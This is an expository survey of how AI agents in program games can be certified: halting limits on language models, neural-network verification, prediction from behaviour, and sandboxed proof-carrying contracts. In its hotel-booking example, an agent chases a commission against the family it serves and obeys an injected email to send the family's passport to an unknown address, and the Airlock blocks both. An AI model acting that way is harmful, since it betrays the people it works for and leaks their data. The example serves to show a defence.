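Turner accepts that such a language cannot express every computable function. To allow for programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems, he separates data, which are finite, from codata, which may be infinite. A program that produces codata can run forever, but it must produce each piece after a finite amount of work. An agent in a repeated game with no last round could work the same way, with a certificate that limits the steps it takes for each move.

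The more common problem is that a total language may reject a program that clearly stops. Turner's discipline lets a function call itself only on a part of its input, such as the rest of a list, or *n* − 1 when the input is *n*. Euclid's algorithm breaks this rule. It finds the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b* by replacing them with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, which is smaller than *b* but need not be *b* − 1. To satisfy the rule, the programmer can add a counter that starts at *b* + 1 and falls by one at each call. The remainder also falls by at least one each time, so the algorithm finishes before the counter reaches 0.

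The proof assistants Coq (now Rocq) and Idris offer a second way. They let the programmer prove that some quantity, here the remainder, decreases at each call.

People have written substantial software under these rules. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, consists largely of Coq programs, and its developers proved in Coq that it translates correctly. Some of its analyses repeat a calculation until the result stops changing. The developers capped the number of repetitions at a trillion instead of proving that the result always stops changing, and their proofs also cover the case in which an analysis reaches the cap. In practice no analysis should reach it, so the only effect of the cap is a few extra lines of code.

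CompCert was chosen to suit the method, so we cannot infer from its success how often it is hard to prove that an ordinary program stops. Good figures on this are hard to find. Pérez-Acle's 98.2% is about safety in tiny programs. The packet filters and kernel programs discussed earlier mostly needed proofs about memory, and the Camelot compiler found only linear limits. All of these figures also depend on the tool, because one prover may fail on a program that another prover, or the program's own author, could easily handle.

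An author who cannot prove that an agent stays within the time limit can usually add a clock that stops it at the limit. This is less helpful for an agent that needs more time than the rules allow, such as DupocBot with its full proof search. If the rules allow only a billion steps, a clocked DupocBot will defect whenever it has not found a proof by then, including against opponents with which the full search would have led it to cooperate. Rewriting the program helps only if the author can make it find the same proofs faster.

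## Can today's AI agents carry such certificates?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special end marker. Nothing guarantees that it will ever produce one, so, as Melo and colleagues point out, the software that runs the model stops it after a fixed number of tokens. This makes the model a clocked program, and its owner can certify a time limit with a short proof about one loop.

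### A limit that depends only on size

To produce a token, a language model uses each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁵ for 10,000 tokens. Reading a token takes about as much work as writing one, so reading an opponent's 500-token program adds 5%. The model also performs a step called attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. If the model has 80 layers and represents each token by 10,000 numbers, attention adds about 8% for 10,000 tokens and 80% for 100,000.

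A computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the 10,000 tokens in about 20 seconds, which is short enough for an opponent to wait. But the limit depends only on the model's size, not on the values of its parameters, so a model trained to cooperate can have the same certificate as one trained to defect.

To predict exactly which action the model will take, a predictor more or less has to run it, though a smaller model might often guess correctly. The code is a short loop around 100 billion numbers, and nobody knows a general way to get the exact output from those numbers with much less computation than running the model. Two language models that try to predict each other by running each other therefore face the same obstacle as any other two programs that simulate each other.

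### Repeating the run

A predictor needs the model's parameters to repeat a run, and many developers keep these secret. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders can often query a deployed model without seeing its parameters. A query can replace a simulation only if the owner answers with the same model that will play the match. The predictor has to trust the owner on this or ask for remote attestation.

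Two runs of the same model can also differ. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A predictor can reproduce the draws if the owner publishes the random numbers in advance; otherwise it can only estimate probabilities. If an agent defects one time in a hundred, a predictor needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one defection.

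Even with the randomness removed, two computers may produce different outputs because they round numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a contest for verification tools, where the organisers had to keep the software versions and processor type the same to make borderline results reproducible. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and all the later text may then change.

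Most agents also use tools. The model generates a search request or a program, other software runs it, and the model continues with the result. A program that the model writes may run forever, so each tool needs its own clock. The loop around the model needs one too, because Melo and colleagues show that it can keep calling the model forever even if every call halts. Clocks can bound the whole process without making it repeatable. If the agent's action depends on a web page that changes every minute, its code and its opponent's code no longer determine what it will do.

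### AI built only from parts that halt

Melo and colleagues want developers to start with a finite set of components that provably halt and combine them only in ways that guarantee the result halts too. Ordinary neural networks already qualify, because each layer does a fixed amount of computation, and so does a stack of layers. For an agent that runs in a loop, they suggest a counter that eventually forces it into a final state it cannot leave. They would like about 32 such states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. They also want the agent to halt within a feasible number of steps, and give 2⁸⁰ as an example. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would take two weeks to run that many steps.

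If an AI always halts, a second program, the judge, can inspect each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. This always works if the judge also halts, and nobody has to predict the AI. But the result is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. They also note that a developer could use the same construction to build a provably misaligned AI.

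Their broader claim, that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, holds only for inputs of limited length. A program can halt on every input while its behaviour over all input lengths remains undecidable, as the earlier example of a fast program that simulates another machine shows. Language models have a maximum input length, but this helps only in principle, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a reliable verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs.

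### Proofs about neural networks

A verifier that looks inside the network can do better. It starts with a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. It then tries to prove that the network's output has some property for every input in that region.

Suppose a tiny network receives a number *x* between −1 and 1 and computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and a verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate puts the sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the region at 0. In each half, one of the terms is always 0, so the sum is at most 1. The best tools combine this kind of splitting with much sharper estimates. But every split can double the number of cases, and a large network may need a great many splits.

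In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave 13 tools a main set of 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks were small by the standards of language models:

| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | e.g. recognise when users ask if they are talking to a machine | 4,000 |
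| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | classify small images | 68,000–76,000 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | classify images into 200 categories | 3.6 million |
| VGGNet-16 | classify photographs | 138 million |

Even VGGNet-16, the largest, has about 700 times fewer parameters than the language model in the example above. Language models are transformers, and the two vision transformers in the table were over a million times smaller than that model. Their designers had made them shallow and narrow so that the verifiers had a chance of succeeding, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly. The verifiers only had to consider tiny changes to a given image, at most 1/255 of the full range for each colour value, so their proofs don't cover completely different images.

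The competition also includes problems that show why verification is hard by turning logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer. Take the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). A neuron that computes max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable are enough to check that each variable is 0 or 1 rather than something in between. Some input passes all these tests exactly when the formula has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every such network could therefore quickly solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

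*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that accept or reject texts, and how hard it is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. The question is undecidable for idealised transformers that calculate with exact numbers. It becomes decidable if each number has a fixed number of bits, as in real computers, but can still take exponential time or more. For texts of up to *n* tokens, with *n* written in unary, it is NP-complete, as is the question of whether an agent with a certified limit defects on some *n*-bit input.

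A verifier's answer is also not yet a certificate. The competition counted 94 answers from the fourth-place tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or missing a required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

For large language models, researchers have mostly turned from proofs about all inputs to probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's output has a given property, accounting for all possible outputs, including rare ones that sampling would probably miss. Its tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims for guaranteed bounds on rare behaviour, where earlier methods gave only estimates. Such bounds could help in a program game, because the players know the input and need only the probability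 of each action.

### What an agent's record reveals

If the parameters are secret, an opponent may have to rely on the agent's past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much that behaviour can reveal about an agent that always takes the action it expects to work best. The paper assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in its past environment.

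Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Treatment 1 always works for them, and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI now has to treat patients who take another drug that gives everyone this level. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at that level. The AI might believe that only treatment 0 would work for them, and expect success rates of 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. Or it might believe that only treatment 1 would work for them, and expect 100% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done, so nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose.

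The observer can say more if the new situation was common in the data. If more than two thirds of the patients in the data had this blood pressure level, and the success rates were unchanged, treatment 1 would be better under every belief that fits the data. But the observer cannot rule out any decision if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, or if the AI's real goal could be anything.

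An unfamiliar opponent can be a new situation of this kind for an agent in a program game. A predictor that can run the agent on that opponent's code does not have to guess what the agent believes.

### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can also predict how programs will behave. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested them on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct for about 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for about 84% after they scrambled all the names. Programs that make random choices were harder for the models to predict.

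All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But this task doesn't require a language model, because the researchers got the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, which takes very little computation. A language model is more useful for predicting what running the program can't show, such as what it would do against opponents that nobody has written yet.

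The same researchers had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Before each match, a model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first match. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the programs mostly grew more complex.

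These experiments suggest a way around the limits on predicting language models. A model can write a small program to play on its behalf. The opponent then has to predict only that program, which can carry a certificate like the checksum agent's. The researchers did not try this, and they left open whether programs written by language models can meet safety requirements that a machine can check.

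In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player submits a strategy in plain English instead of code. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or keep all of it, and a language model applies that player's strategy after reading the other player's. In a tournament of nine strategies, all seven that took the other player's strategy into account kept everything when they faced the selfish one. One of the seven shares exactly when the other player would share with it. When it plays a copy of itself, sharing and refusing are both logically consistent with the strategy, as with copying agents, and the language model chose to share.

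Glass uses plain English partly because of a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models can interpret a strategy however its author words it, but they sometimes misread one, and their conclusions are not proofs.

### Certifying actions instead of agents

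With the Proof-Carrying Contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, nobody needs to predict the agent, because it runs in a sandbox, the Airlock, that performs only actions that provably comply with the contract. In the travel example, the family cannot inspect the agency's agent.

The contract allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Both parties have agreed on a language model and a prompt to produce the ratings. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission, but it has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, and the Airlock returns the same recorded 5. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros.

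Later, an email tells the agent to send the family's passport to an unknown address, and the agent tries to do so. The Airlock blocks this because the contract permits sending the passport only to the consulate. It does not need to detect that the email was an attack or that the agent was seeking a commission.

The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. Each tool comes with a model of its possible effects, written D. For a request with input *i*, the agent must prove the following for every state *s* of the system that fits what the agent can see:

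- D allows at least one result for this request.
- If D allows a state *s′* at any time during the request, then *s′* satisfies the contract.

Suppose the agent has spent 900 of its 2,000 euros and wants to book a room for at most 600, including fees. Every possible result leaves the total at 1,500 or less, so the agent can easily prove that it stays within the budget. A third booking for up to 600 euros could bring the total to 2,100, so the agent could not prove this. Without the first condition, a request outside the tool's model would pass automatically, since there would be no results to check.

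The situation may also change while the agent prepares its proof, for instance if a price rises, so the proof has to cover every change the model allows within a stated number of the Airlock's regular updates. If the proof arrives too late, the agent has to try again.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that these rules hold at every moment, even if an attacker controls the agent. The proofs assume nothing about the agent's code, goals or thinking time, but they do assume that the proof checker and the Airlock's software are correct and that the tools behave as modeled. If a hotel charges more than the model allows, the family can exceed its budget despite a valid proof. The parties also have to write down what they actually want, because a hotel the family would hate still satisfies the contract if its rating is 8.

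The proofs do not show that a request will ever finish, and the Airlock waits for each request to finish before it does anything else. Refunding the family's fee by the deadline therefore also depends on the tools responding in time. A certified time limit on the tools, rather than on the agent, would still be useful here.

The family knows that the agent will not overspend, but it cannot tell which hotel the agent will choose or whether it will arrange the trip at all. In some games, knowing what an agent will not do is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an Airlock could collect both players' moves, then have both cooperate if both submitted C and have both defect otherwise. A player would then lose nothing by submitting C, and neither would have to predict the other. Ciliberto and colleagues have developed the method only for one agent under one contract, so it would have to be extended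 for this use.

### Certified skills and budgets

Proofs about actions have to accompany every request, but if agents exchange programs instead, one proof can cover all future uses. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes a hypothetical market in which AI agents sell each other new skills as pieces of code with proofs attached. The buyer runs the code itself, so it knows which program is running and does not need attestation. The buyer can add the skill as a separate module, and the proof has to cover only that module, not the rest of the seller.

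The buyer still has to decide what the proof should establish. The buyer could require that the code computes the right function, which usually takes the most work to prove. Or the buyer could require only that the code does not interfere with other modules, or that its running time does not leak secrets. A skill that provably leaves other modules alone may still give bad advice. Choosing the right requirement remains hard, according to the post.

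Some recent systems apply these ideas to the agents' own tools and budgets. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon that lets an agent turn a task it often repeats into a small program in Lean. The program's type lists the permissions it needs, such as access to a certain folder. The system accepts the program only if the agent already has those permissions, so the agent can give itself new abilities without gaining new permissions.

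Agents in this system can also create other agents and lend them part of their budget. If an agent with 100 units lends 40 to one helper and 30 to another, it keeps 30, and the helpers can lend only from what they have received. Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that the first agent and all the agents descended from it can never use more in total than the first agent's budget. The theorem covers a single batch of loans, and they have not yet extended it to later loans and repayments. Like a time limit, this bound restricts how much the agents use but doesn't show what they will do.

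### Cheaper proofs

All these schemes would once have taken a great deal of work because people had to write the proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives figures for two well-known projects. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. The compiler CompCert has more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler code. Changes were laborious too. After the seL4 team added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

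Donaldson thinks language models have changed this, and that those of late 2025 were a turning point. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation, mostly written by language models in two months, is almost as long as the seL4 proof. Two researchers also used the coding agent Claude Code to write the second-best tool in the 2026 verification competition in two months.

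These cases suggest that proofs have become much easier to produce, but they do not measure how much easier. The number of lines is a poor guide to a proof's difficulty, especially across different proof systems, and a language model may write longer proofs than a person would. People also still have to decide what to prove.

The savings are greatest for programs that somebody understands, such as a small agent or the software around a language model. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to build formally verified software for running language models. Such software could come with a proof that it stops the model after 10,000 tokens. Proving what the model will write is much harder, because nobody yet understands its 100 billion parameters well enough to write such a proof.
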